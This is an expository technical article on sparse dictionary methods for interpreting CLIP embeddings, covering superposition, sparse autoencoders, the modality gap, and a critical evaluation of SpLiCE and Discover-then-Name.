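# Sparse concept dictionaries for interpreting CLIP embeddings

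## CLIP embeddings and what it means to decompose them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other turns text into a list of the same length, and training brings the two lists close together when the text fits the picture. Each list is called an embedding and often has 512 or 768 entries. Embeddings are useful for many tasks, from searching photographs by description to classifying pictures without labelled examples of the classes, but nobody can tell what an individual entry stands for by looking at it.

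Sparse dictionary methods rewrite an embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions. As an invented example, a holiday photograph might become 0.5 times a direction associated with umbrellas, plus 0.3 times one for stripes, plus 0.2 times one for beaches. A person could then read off what the model has encoded about the picture, and perhaps find a bias. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the model produces its embeddings.

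### Training and zero-shot classification

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, using batches of 32,768 pairs. An image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) processes the images, and a text encoder (a transformer) processes the texts. CLIP then maps each output into a shared space by matrix multiplication and scales every embedding to length 1.

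Closeness in this space means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1 it is simply the dot product. A batch yields an N × N table of these similarities. N entries belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N, more than a billion at this batch size, combine a picture with some other picture's text. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers the rest. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write out the image-to-text half of the loss, where $x_i$ is the embedding of image i and $y_i$ that of its text:

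$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i. A second term does the same for the right image for each text, and the full loss averages the two. The temperature τ is learned, and it ended at 1/100 in CLIP. At that value, a text whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another text's gets about 150 times the probability. Small differences in angle therefore matter a lot, so a decomposition that reproduces an embedding only roughly can change these probabilities substantially.

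The loss rewards picking the right caption as a whole from the batch. Radford and colleagues chose this over predicting captions word by word because the model learned faster. An encoder can do well without recording everything a caption mentions, as long as what it records distinguishes that caption from the others in the batch.

Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison. To sort pictures into classes, one writes a text such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, embeds the texts, and assigns each picture to the class whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. This matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP did much worse at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at classifying satellite images. The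 procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, so a text embedding already serves as a direction along which to measure pictures.

### Why single coordinates are unreadable

The loss depends on the embeddings only through their dot products, and applying the same rotation R to every embedding leaves those unchanged: (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this symmetry holds for any unconstrained loss that relies only on pairwise similarity. CLIP's two final projection matrices can absorb the rotation, so for every trained CLIP there are infinitely many others that behave identically but have different coordinates. We therefore have no reason, based on the loss, to expect "striped" to line up with a coordinate axis in any of them.

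Wang and colleagues also looked at the embedding coordinates of SimCLR, a contrastive model for images alone. The images with the highest values on a single coordinate came from different classes, such as animals and aeroplanes, and almost every coordinate was non-zero for every image.

### Directions and superposition

Even if the axes carry no meaning, other directions might. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties of their input as directions. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Most later work uses the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which each property, or "feature", has its own direction $w_i$, and an input with feature values $f_1, f_2, \dots$ has the representation $f_1w_1+f_2w_2+\dots$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues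 deliberately allow for features that no human understands, so a true feature direction need not be a concept in the everyday sense.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes several claims of different strength that the word "linear" can cover. A flat boundary may divide the embeddings of striped things from the rest (separability). Stripedness may have one consistent direction. The vectors for simple concepts may also add up to the vector for the compound, so that "striped" plus "umbrella" gives "striped umbrella" (additivity). Separability holds for many modern models, but writing an embedding as a weighted sum of concept directions assumes additivity, which evidence of separability does not establish.

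Researchers disagree about how far to trust the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong form. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because no single nonlinear feature contradicts it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the test data. For example, arithmetic on one set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Most of the evidence they collect concerns language models, so CLIP's final embedding needs separate tests.

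Even if CLIP represents concepts linearly, it can't give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. A 512-dimensional space holds at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and people can name far more than 512 things in photographs. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The features then interfere with one another, so if two of them have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.1, one feature present at strength 1 makes the other appear present at strength 0.1.

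Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

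Recovering features is a separate problem from storing them, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises the theory by the kind of read-out allowed. Two sparse features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Any linear read-out then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas the error of a linear map followed by a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can approach zero as the features become rarer. With many features, a single linear map that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly quadratically with the number of features present together. A search for the sparsest explanation can work with a number that grows linearly, up to a logarithmic factor.

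Unreadable coordinates do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perfectly perpendicular features also produce unreadable coordinates when they are rotated away from the axes. For CLIP, the rotation argument alone is enough reason to expect unreadable coordinates.

### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning looks for the directions and the weights together. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, state it for CLIP-style models as follows. Stack n embeddings of d numbers each as the rows of a matrix A, and find a dictionary D with c rows and a matrix of codes Z such that

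$$A\approx ZD,\qquad\text{by minimising }\|A-ZD\|_F^2,$$

with nearly all entries of Z equal to zero. The double bars stand for the sum of squared errors over all entries. Each row of D is an atom, and each row of Z is the sparse code of one embedding. For a single embedding x this reads $x\approx z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots+z_cd_c$, with perhaps 20 of the weights different from zero. Papadimitriou and colleagues call the directions "concepts". "Atom" is the safer word, since a direction that helps to rebuild embeddings may or may not match anything a person would recognise.

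A dictionary usually has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete, and if it spans the space, it can rebuild any embedding exactly in infinitely many ways. Only sparsity, a limit on the number of non-zero weights (written $\ell_0$), makes one of these codes preferable to another. The limit also makes the reconstruction less accurate, so researchers report $\ell_0$ alongside a measure of how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

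A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, its encoder computes the code z and its decoder the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z=\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b$$

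Here b is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one unit of the network, a latent, and the latent's row in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom. In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, and a larger λ buys sparser codes at the cost of accuracy. The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

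- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and leaves the rest to the penalty on z.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each embedding.
- A BatchTopK SAE makes the selection across a whole batch, so that a crowded picture can use more latents than a plain one.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.
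- A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must already give a usable reconstruction and larger groups refine it.
- A matching pursuit SAE picks atoms one at a time, each time taking the atom that best fits what is left of the embedding and subtracting its contribution.

Papadimitriou and colleagues compared three types of SAE (TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) with older forms of dictionary learning on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Across CLIP and three other vision-language models, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better at a given sparsity, with BatchTopK slightly ahead.

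That comparison concerns only reconstruction, and no term in the loss refers to human concepts. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues argue that neither the architecture nor good reconstruction justifies assuming that latents match concepts, so someone has to check whether they do. The check can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

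### The modality gap

CLIP embeds images and texts in a shared space, but it places a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" in different regions of that space. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the text embeddings, where all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. They named this separation the modality gap.

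Liang and colleagues explain the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings as follows. An encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, even when its weights are random. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so the gap exists before training starts. The contrastive loss then preserves it. When they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose at CLIP's temperature, though not at much higher ones. They also trained two small models from scratch. In the ordinary one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they almost removed the gap before training, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

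Later work disputes what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a simulation without the suspected causes still ended with a gap, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and biased training data, and notes that narrowing the gap after training may worsen the model's performance. Liang and colleagues had found that widening the gap slightly improved accuracy on some datasets, while narrowing it did so on others.

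Zero-shot classification barely suffers from any of this. If every text embedding shifts by the same vector v, a picture x gains the same amount x·v for every class, and the ranking stays put (apart from small effects of rescaling to length 1). Rebuilding an image embedding out of text directions has no such protection. Suppose every text direction $t_j$, of length 1, has a cosine similarity of at least a > 0 with m, the unit vector towards the centre of the text region. Then for any weights $w_j\ge 0$,

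$$\Big(\sum_j w_jt_j\Big)\cdot m\;\ge\; a\sum_j w_j\;\ge\; a\,\Big\|\sum_j w_jt_j\Big\|,$$

so the sum lies in the same cone as the texts. An image embedding outside that cone stays out of reach however many words the dictionary contains. Negative weights would lift the restriction, but Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, object that a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning; they subtract the average image and the average text embedding first. Learned dictionaries run into the gap in another form, since most of their atoms turn out to be active for images only or for texts only.

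### Where a dictionary can come from

The atoms in SpLiCE's dictionary are CLIP embeddings of common words and two-word phrases, so every atom has a name from the start. But the method can only express concepts its vocabulary covers, and it has to deal with the modality gap before it can describe an image.

Training an SAE on the embeddings doesn't require a word list. The SAE learns the atoms that best reconstruct the embeddings, but someone has to name them afterwards, for instance by looking at the images that activate a latent most strongly or by finding the word whose text embedding is nearest to the atom. A plausible name can still be wrong.

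A model can also be changed so that its coordinates are sparse from the start. Wang and colleagues did this for image-only models by putting a ReLU at the end of the encoder, which makes every coordinate non-negative. Rotating a sparse non-negative code generally produces negative entries, so this largely removes the freedom to rotate the embedding that made its coordinates arbitrary. About 90% of the coordinates were then zero for any given picture, and the pictures that activated a coordinate belonged to the same class more often than before. Some capacity went unused in some runs, with 86 of 512 coordinates inactive on every picture. Because the model must be trained with the constraint in place, the resulting coordinates describe that model and not the CLIP that people already use.

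Three questions apply to all of these methods. The first is whether the atoms correspond to concepts that people recognise, on evidence that a random dictionary would fail to produce. The second is how to read a combination of concepts out of an embedding. The options range from a dot product with each atom to a full sparse search, but the sum of "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" is the same whichever of the two objects is red. The third is where the decomposition fails. The reconstruction may lose something the model relies on, one concept may be spread across many atoms, or CLIP may never have encoded the information in a form that a sum of directions can express.

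## A dictionary made of words: SpLiCE

SpLiCE rebuilds the CLIP embedding of a picture from the embeddings of a few common words and two-word phrases. For a photograph of a man skiing across a snowy field, the largest weights were 0.08 for "powder", 0.07 each for "snowboard" and "skiing", and 0.06 for "slopes". Bhalla and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2024. Most of their experiments use OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an openly available version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 entries.

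Codes like this are easy to read, but the procedure can find a weighted sum of words for almost any vector, including a meaningless one. A sum of plausible words therefore may not describe what CLIP encoded.

### The vocabulary

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs from the web. After filtering out unsafe material, Bhalla and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. Earlier methods had relied on experts or a language model to propose concepts for one task, such as telling bird species apart. Choosing words by frequency avoids tying the dictionary to a task, but the selection still depends on how people write captions on the web.

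Two pruning rules remove redundant entries. No two atoms may have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and a two-word phrase is removed if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings.

The choice of caption dataset seems to matter little. On CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 classes), 10,000 single words from COCO's captions gave almost exactly the same results as 10,000 from LAION. Lists of 5,000 words reconstructed the embeddings equally well but gave lower zero-shot accuracy.

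### Centring and the objective

To deal with the modality gap, SpLiCE first centres the picture embeddings and the text embeddings separately on the origin. Write f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and σ for rescaling to length 1. Each word or phrase $t_i$ then gives an atom $c_i$, and the picture x gives a target z:

$$c_i=\sigma\big(g(t_i)-\mu_{\text{con}}\big),\qquad z=\sigma\big(f(x)-\mu_{\text{img}}\big)$$

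Here $\mu_{\text{con}}$ is the mean embedding of the vocabulary and $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the mean embedding of COCO's training photographs. Before centring, the average cosine similarity was around 0.3 between two COCO photographs and between two captions, and around zero between a photograph and a caption. After centring, all three averages were zero.

Subtracting a mean might remove information about content as well as modality. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image mean and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", terms that would suit nearly any photograph on the web. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to location encoders, networks that compute embeddings for places on Earth. It adds back a mean for locations instead of the image mean, since each kind of input needs its own mean.

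Ideally, one would search for the smallest set of words whose weighted sum points within some small angle of z. With 15,000 atoms an exact search is out of reach, so SpLiCE solves a lasso problem, which penalises the sum of the weights in place of their number:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The columns of C are the atoms. A λ of about 0.2 to 0.3 left between 5 and 20 non-zero weights for most datasets. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A GPU can process 1,024 pictures at once.

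Under the penalty, a word gets a positive weight only if its dot product with what the other words leave unexplained is greater than λ. At the solution, $c_i\cdot(z-Cw)$ equals λ for every word in use and is at most λ for every unused word. Because the words in use still have a positive dot product with the residual $z-Cw$, the sum $Cw$ is shorter than $z$. SpLiCE recovers a dense embedding by rescaling $Cw$ to length 1, adding the image mean and rescaling again.

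### One phrase or two words

A two-dimensional example shows why phrases need their own pruning rule. Suppose the dictionary holds "black" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "black dog" at (0.707, 0.707), and a picture's embedding is also (0.707, 0.707). With λ = 0.25, the objective to minimize is the squared error plus half the sum of the weights.

If only the phrase has a weight, w, the cost is

$$(1-w)^2+0.5\,w,$$

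which is lowest at w = 0.75, where it comes to 0.06 + 0.38 = 0.44. If "black" and "dog" each have the weight a, the cost is

$$2\,(0.707-a)^2+a,$$

which is lowest at a = 0.46 and comes to 0.58. Adding "black" to the phrase doesn't help either: its product with the unexplained remainder is 0.18, below the 0.25 it would need.

Both sums match the picture's direction exactly, so they reconstruct it equally well once rescaled. The phrase wins because it needs less total weight. To reach a vector of length 1, the phrase needs a weight of 1, whereas the two words need 0.707 each, or 1.41 in total. (By the triangle inequality, two different words always need a total weight of more than 1.) The resulting code would contain "black dog" but neither "black" nor "dog", so someone who searched the codes for dogs would miss the picture.

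Removing phrases that lie close to the average of their words prevents this. The threshold of 0.9 seems sensible here, because the phrase alone would stop giving a lower objective value than the two words once its cosine similarity with their average fell to about 0.9. This estimate assumes that the words are perpendicular and depends on the choice of λ, so it is not a derivation of the rule.

The real dictionary still contains "black dog" after pruning, so CLIP must embed the phrase some distance from the average of its two words' embeddings. The phrase appears, along with "poodle" and "retriever dog", in the summary for ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, which are black dogs with poodle-like fur.

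Phrases that remain in the vocabulary can still take weight from the words they contain. One COCO photograph got 0.07 for "red umbrella" and 0.06 for "umbrella" (the human caption called the umbrella orange). The weight on "umbrella" would presumably have been larger if "red umbrella" had not been in the vocabulary, which complicates Bhalla and colleagues' reading of a weight as the prominence of the concept in the picture. It is easier to compare one word's weight across pictures than to compare the weights of different words, but only if the vocabulary stays the same.

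### Why the weights cannot be negative

A negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Even when a word has a clear antonym, as "day" has "night", a negative weight on the word does not point in the antonym's direction. Bhalla and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of 71 pairs of antonyms, which would be −1 for exact opposites. The average was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding even less, with an average similarity of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after it.

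Allowing negative weights also improved reconstruction marginally, but it made the words less relevant to what people had said about the pictures. The measure of relevance was the Hausdorff distance between the words in a code and the words in COCO's human captions, which grows when a word in one set has no near neighbour in the other. Negative weights often fell on things absent from the picture. People rarely mention such things in captions, so this measure was bound to count against negative weights, whether or not CLIP encodes absences. The antonym test seems the better argument for excluding them.

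Without centring, non-negative weights would confine the reconstruction to the cone of the text embeddings. Centring removes this obstacle completely, for a reason that takes only a line. The vectors $v_i=g(t_i)-\mu_{\text{con}}$ add up to zero, since $\mu_{\text{con}}$ is their own mean, and each $v_i$ equals its length times the atom $c_i$. So for any atom,

$$-c_j=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\|v_i\|}{\|v_j\|}\,c_i .$$

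The negative of the "tiger" vector is a positive combination of all the other atoms in the dictionary, so if the atoms span the space, non-negative weights can reproduce any embedding. By Carathéodory's theorem, 512 atoms are always enough in 512 dimensions, but reproducing an embedding with only 10 or 20 is difficult.

### When a sparse decomposition exists

Bhalla and colleagues also ask what would have to be true for a few words to suffice. They assume that two hidden vectors generate each picture and each text. One, ω, gives the strength of every concept. The other, ε, covers everything non-semantic, such as camera orientation and lighting in pictures or an arbitrary choice between synonyms in text. A sparse decomposition exists if

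- pictures and texts contain few concepts, so that at most α entries of ω are non-zero;
- CLIP's embeddings depend on ω and ignore ε;
- the embeddings are linear in ω;
- a picture and a text with the same ω get the same embedding.

By linearity, the picture's embedding is a sum over concepts, where each term is $\omega_i$ times the embedding of a picture that contains only concept i. Because pictures and texts with the same ω have the same embedding, a text embedding can replace each of these picture embeddings. The weights are then the concept strengths, and at most α of them are nonzero. The proof in the appendix also needs the assumption that a single word expresses each basic concept, which the main text leaves out.

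They find that CLIP violates two of the conditions. The modality gap violates the last one, and they conclude from their reconstruction results that CLIP does encode ε.

The SpLiCE paper treats linearity as the most critical condition and supports it with a test that joins two images into one. Linearity can't hold exactly, because doubling every concept strength would have to double the embedding, and CLIP rescales all embeddings to length 1. At most, it holds for the embeddings' directions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so these failures don't prove that short sums of words can't work. But the theory doesn't guarantee that they will, so the case for SpLiCE has to come from experiments.

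### Accuracy with few words

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE primarily as a way to interpret embeddings, not as a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decompositions can also replace the original embeddings. They test this by rebuilding each embedding from its sparse code and running zero-shot classification with the rebuilt embeddings. The figures below compare SpLiCE with their own run of unmodified CLIP.

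| Dataset | Non-zero weights | SpLiCE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten classes of objects) | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 20–35 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 20–35 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 20–35 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.768 | 0.750 |
| MIT States (objects in various states) | 512 | 0.474 | 0.469 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

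With 20 to 35 words, accuracy on scenes barely drops, but on VOC 2007 it falls by nine percentage points, more than the "minor drop" Bhalla and colleagues describe. Even fewer words are enough for CIFAR100 and MIT States. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a vocabulary of single words only, they found that fewer than five non-zero weights gave accuracy similar to CLIP's on both datasets.

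The rows with 512 weights are the least informative, although they look the most impressive, because non-negative sums of that many atoms can reproduce any embedding exactly. The same is almost certainly true of a dictionary of 15,000 random directions, so matching CLIP at 512 weights is almost no evidence that the atoms are good.

Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, give similarly flat results. A probe trained on CLIP's own embeddings of CIFAR100 scored 0.97 on those embeddings. The same probe scored 0.96 on SpLiCE's reconstructions with three non-zero weights and 0.97 with 117. On MIT States, the probe's score stayed between 0.883 and 0.884 as the number of weights rose from four to 27. The CIFAR100 scores differ so little between three words and 117 that we can't learn much from them about what the other 114 words contribute.

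Retrieval needs more non-zero weights, because the reconstruction has to match one caption out of many. With about 50 non-zero weights, the single-word version loses roughly 15% of recall on sets of 1,024 COCO images.

Changing SpLiCE's design made it worse in most respects. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the dictionary's words with a list of concepts that a language model had generated for earlier methods, zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR100 both got significantly worse. Leaving out the centring harmed accuracy, reconstruction and relevance to the captions.

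### Why reconstruction is no better than with random atoms

The dictionary of words was often no better than 15,000 random directions at rebuilding embeddings, as measured by cosine similarity to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues also learned dictionaries of the same size directly from embeddings of COCO pictures or captions, and these rebuilt the embeddings more accurately at a given sparsity level.

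A random dictionary is a stronger baseline than it sounds. By a rough calculation, the best of 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with any given embedding, and a well-chosen combination of 20 gets considerably closer. Still, if CLIP's embeddings were sums of a few word directions, a dictionary of words should do much better than a random one.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the result to ε, the non-semantic content that CLIP encodes along with meaning. They argue that the words capture only the meaning, so the reconstruction misses much of the vector but keeps the semantic content. As evidence, they cite zero-shot accuracy, where the word dictionary clearly beats the random and learned dictionaries.

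This comparison shows that two reconstructions with the same overall error can differ in where that error lies, and that the words evidently keep it away from the directions the classification depends on. I doubt that it shows more than that.

Zero-shot classification uses only the dot products between the picture's embedding and those of the class texts. CIFAR100 has 100 classes, so its class texts span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions. Any part of the reconstruction error that is perpendicular to all the class texts adds zero to every class score. A reconstruction could therefore lose everything in the other 412 dimensions and still rank the classes as before. The lost information might include the number of people, their positions and the weather, which are part of the picture's meaning in the ordinary sense, but CIFAR100 accuracy doesn't measure them.

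The test's design also favours dictionaries made of words. The class directions and SpLiCE's atoms are both text embeddings, so the dictionary is likely to have entries near the directions that the test measures. Directions learned from pictures have less of this advantage, and random directions have none. When Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's class names to the dictionary, accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly, which fits this explanation.

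Some of their other results fit poorly with the idea that only noise is lost. Captions describe content, so the lower recall in retrieval suggests that some content is lost too, as does the drop on VOC 2007. Dictionaries trained on pictures give better reconstructions, which shows that part of what the words miss has a regular structure that a few atoms can capture. That structure might still be non-semantic, since lighting is regular too. But the boundary between semantic and non-semantic is unclear. Bhalla and colleagues give camera orientation and lighting as examples of ε, yet they also argue that CLIP encodes perspective, lighting and colour, because SpLiCE put weight on "macro shot" for a close-up and on "blackandwhite bw" for a photograph of horses.

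To support the explanation directly, one would have to examine the remainder z − Cw. If a classifier trained on the remainder could count or locate the objects in a picture, the words would have missed some of the meaning. The explanation would be much more plausible if the remainder changed with the lighting but stayed the same when the objects changed. Accuracy on the reconstruction can't distinguish these cases.

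### Checking the words against people and pictures

A small user study compared SpLiCE with LF-CBM and IP-OMP, two methods that explain a classifier's decisions through named concepts. Participants saw 20 random ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two methods. They judged which explanation was more relevant to the picture, more relevant to the prediction and more informative. They rated SpLiCE significantly higher than IP-OMP on all three criteria (p < 0.01). They also rated it higher than LF-CBM on relevance to the picture and informativeness, but the difference in relevance to the prediction was not significant.

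Bhalla and colleagues call the study small-scale and don't give the number of participants. People shown a picture and a list of words can judge whether the words suit the picture, but not whether CLIP's embedding contains them, so a good image tagger with no connection to CLIP would do well on the same questions.

Whole datasets allow a better check, because one can go back to the images and count. In CIFAR100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class show women in bikinis, in underclothes or partially undressed. SpLiCE can bring out such a bias without anyone having to label the pictures or suspect it beforehand.

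Similar checks succeeded elsewhere. "Lilac flowers" appeared among the concepts for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation pictures contain purple flowers. In a collection of car photographs from 1991 to 2012, the weights on "yellow" and "convertible" generally followed the true share of such cars from year to year. These results are the paper's most convincing evidence that the concepts are meaningful to humans, because they were checked against the pictures and not judged by how plausible the words sound. However, they concern averages over many pictures, and an average can be right when many of the individual codes are wrong.

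### Editing by deleting words

Each weight in a code belongs to a named concept, so one can remove a concept from an embedding by setting its weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" in this way on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They repeated the edit on linear probes by removing the probe's weights for the concept. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 on glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 on gender.

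The edit, which they call surgical, is selective but far from complete. Guessing would score 0.50, so the zero-shot classifier kept half of its margin over chance after the deletion. Presumably other atoms carry some of the same information as "glasses". The edit also applies only to the reconstruction, which had already lost a little accuracy before the deletion (unmodified CLIP scored 0.91 on glasses).

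A second, more practical edit aimed to make a classifier rely less on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds mostly appear against land backgrounds, so a classifier can learn to judge by the background and then fail on waterbirds on land. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest" from a probe. Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 on waterbirds on land and fell by one percentage point on landbirds on land. The method requires someone to choose the words to delete, and it leaves in any background those words don't describe.

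### What a word list misses

SpLiCE's dictionary falls short most obviously on ImageNet, where the method does worse than on other datasets. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names such as "red-breasted merganser" or "American Staffordshire terrier", which a few common words can't describe well. Adding the class names helps, but it makes the dictionary depend on the task, and the user has to know in advance what might be in the pictures.

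Codes also leave out things that the vocabulary surely has a word for. For a picture whose caption mentions a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face, the top seven entries were "vitamin c", "oranges", "fresh orange", "depression", "unhappy", "food background" and "macro shot". Three of these describe the orange, but none mentions the knife. Either CLIP encoded the knife weakly or the penalty removed it, and we can't tell which from the code alone.

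Nouns dominate the codes across datasets, while adjectives and verbs appear rarely and with small weights. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns already carry their meaning, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit". If so, the absence of "yellow" from a code doesn't mean that CLIP failed to encode the colour.

A word's atom also reflects how people use the word in captions, which may differ from its dictionary meaning. For example, "benefit" is the fifth most common concept for ImageNet's face powder class. Benefit is a cosmetics brand, and its name appears in the pictures. A reader who didn't know this would take the word for an error or invent a reason for it.

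The concept "doll" is the hardest to interpret. It appears among the top seven concepts for ImageNet's kimono class, although every picture in the class shows a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP's representations or in the captions it learned from. CLIP might represent people in kimonos as doll-like, or many captions with "doll" might belong to pictures of dolls in Japanese dress, which would move the word's embedding towards kimonos without changing how CLIP embeds the people.

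The dictionary may also be partly responsible. In the earlier version, which had only single words, Bhalla and colleagues found "doll" and "dolls" in third and fourth place. The later vocabulary includes phrases, and for the same kind of picture, "traditional dress", "japanese girl", "tea ceremony" and "traditional wedding" rank above "doll", which drops to seventh. Some of the earlier weight on "doll" was probably there because the vocabulary had no better match, but a user who sees only one vocabulary can't tell how much.

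## Learning the dictionary first and naming it afterwards

The atoms of a sparse autoencoder have no names. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) treats labelling every atom precisely as a separate problem, which SpLiCE avoids by starting from words. The simplest solution is to name each atom after the word whose text embedding is closest to it. But some word is always closest, even to an atom that means nothing, so a name is not evidence that the atom means anything.

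### Discover-then-Name

A concept bottleneck model classifies inputs using only their scores on named concepts. Earlier models for CLIP usually started with the names. A language model such as GPT-3 proposed concepts that might distinguish the classes, and training then fitted a detector for each one. However, CLIP may not be able to detect the concepts that the language model proposes. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order by learning the dictionary first and naming its concepts afterwards.

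They trained a ReLU SAE on CLIP's embeddings of the pictures in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. The training used only the pictures. Most of their experiments with names use a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 entries, and an SAE with 8,192 latents. Each latent c has an atom $p_c$, and its name is the best match among the 20,000 most frequent English words:

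$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\ \cos\big(p_c,\,T(v)\big)$$

Here T is CLIP's text encoder and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. (The formula in the paper has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Rao and colleagues justify the rule by imagining a picture that contains only concept $c$. Its reconstruction would point in the same direction as the atom $p_c$, so $p_c$ should resemble the embedding of a caption for that picture. The rule is in effect zero-shot classification, with the atom in place of a picture and 20,000 words as the classes, and it tolerates the modality gap for the same reason.

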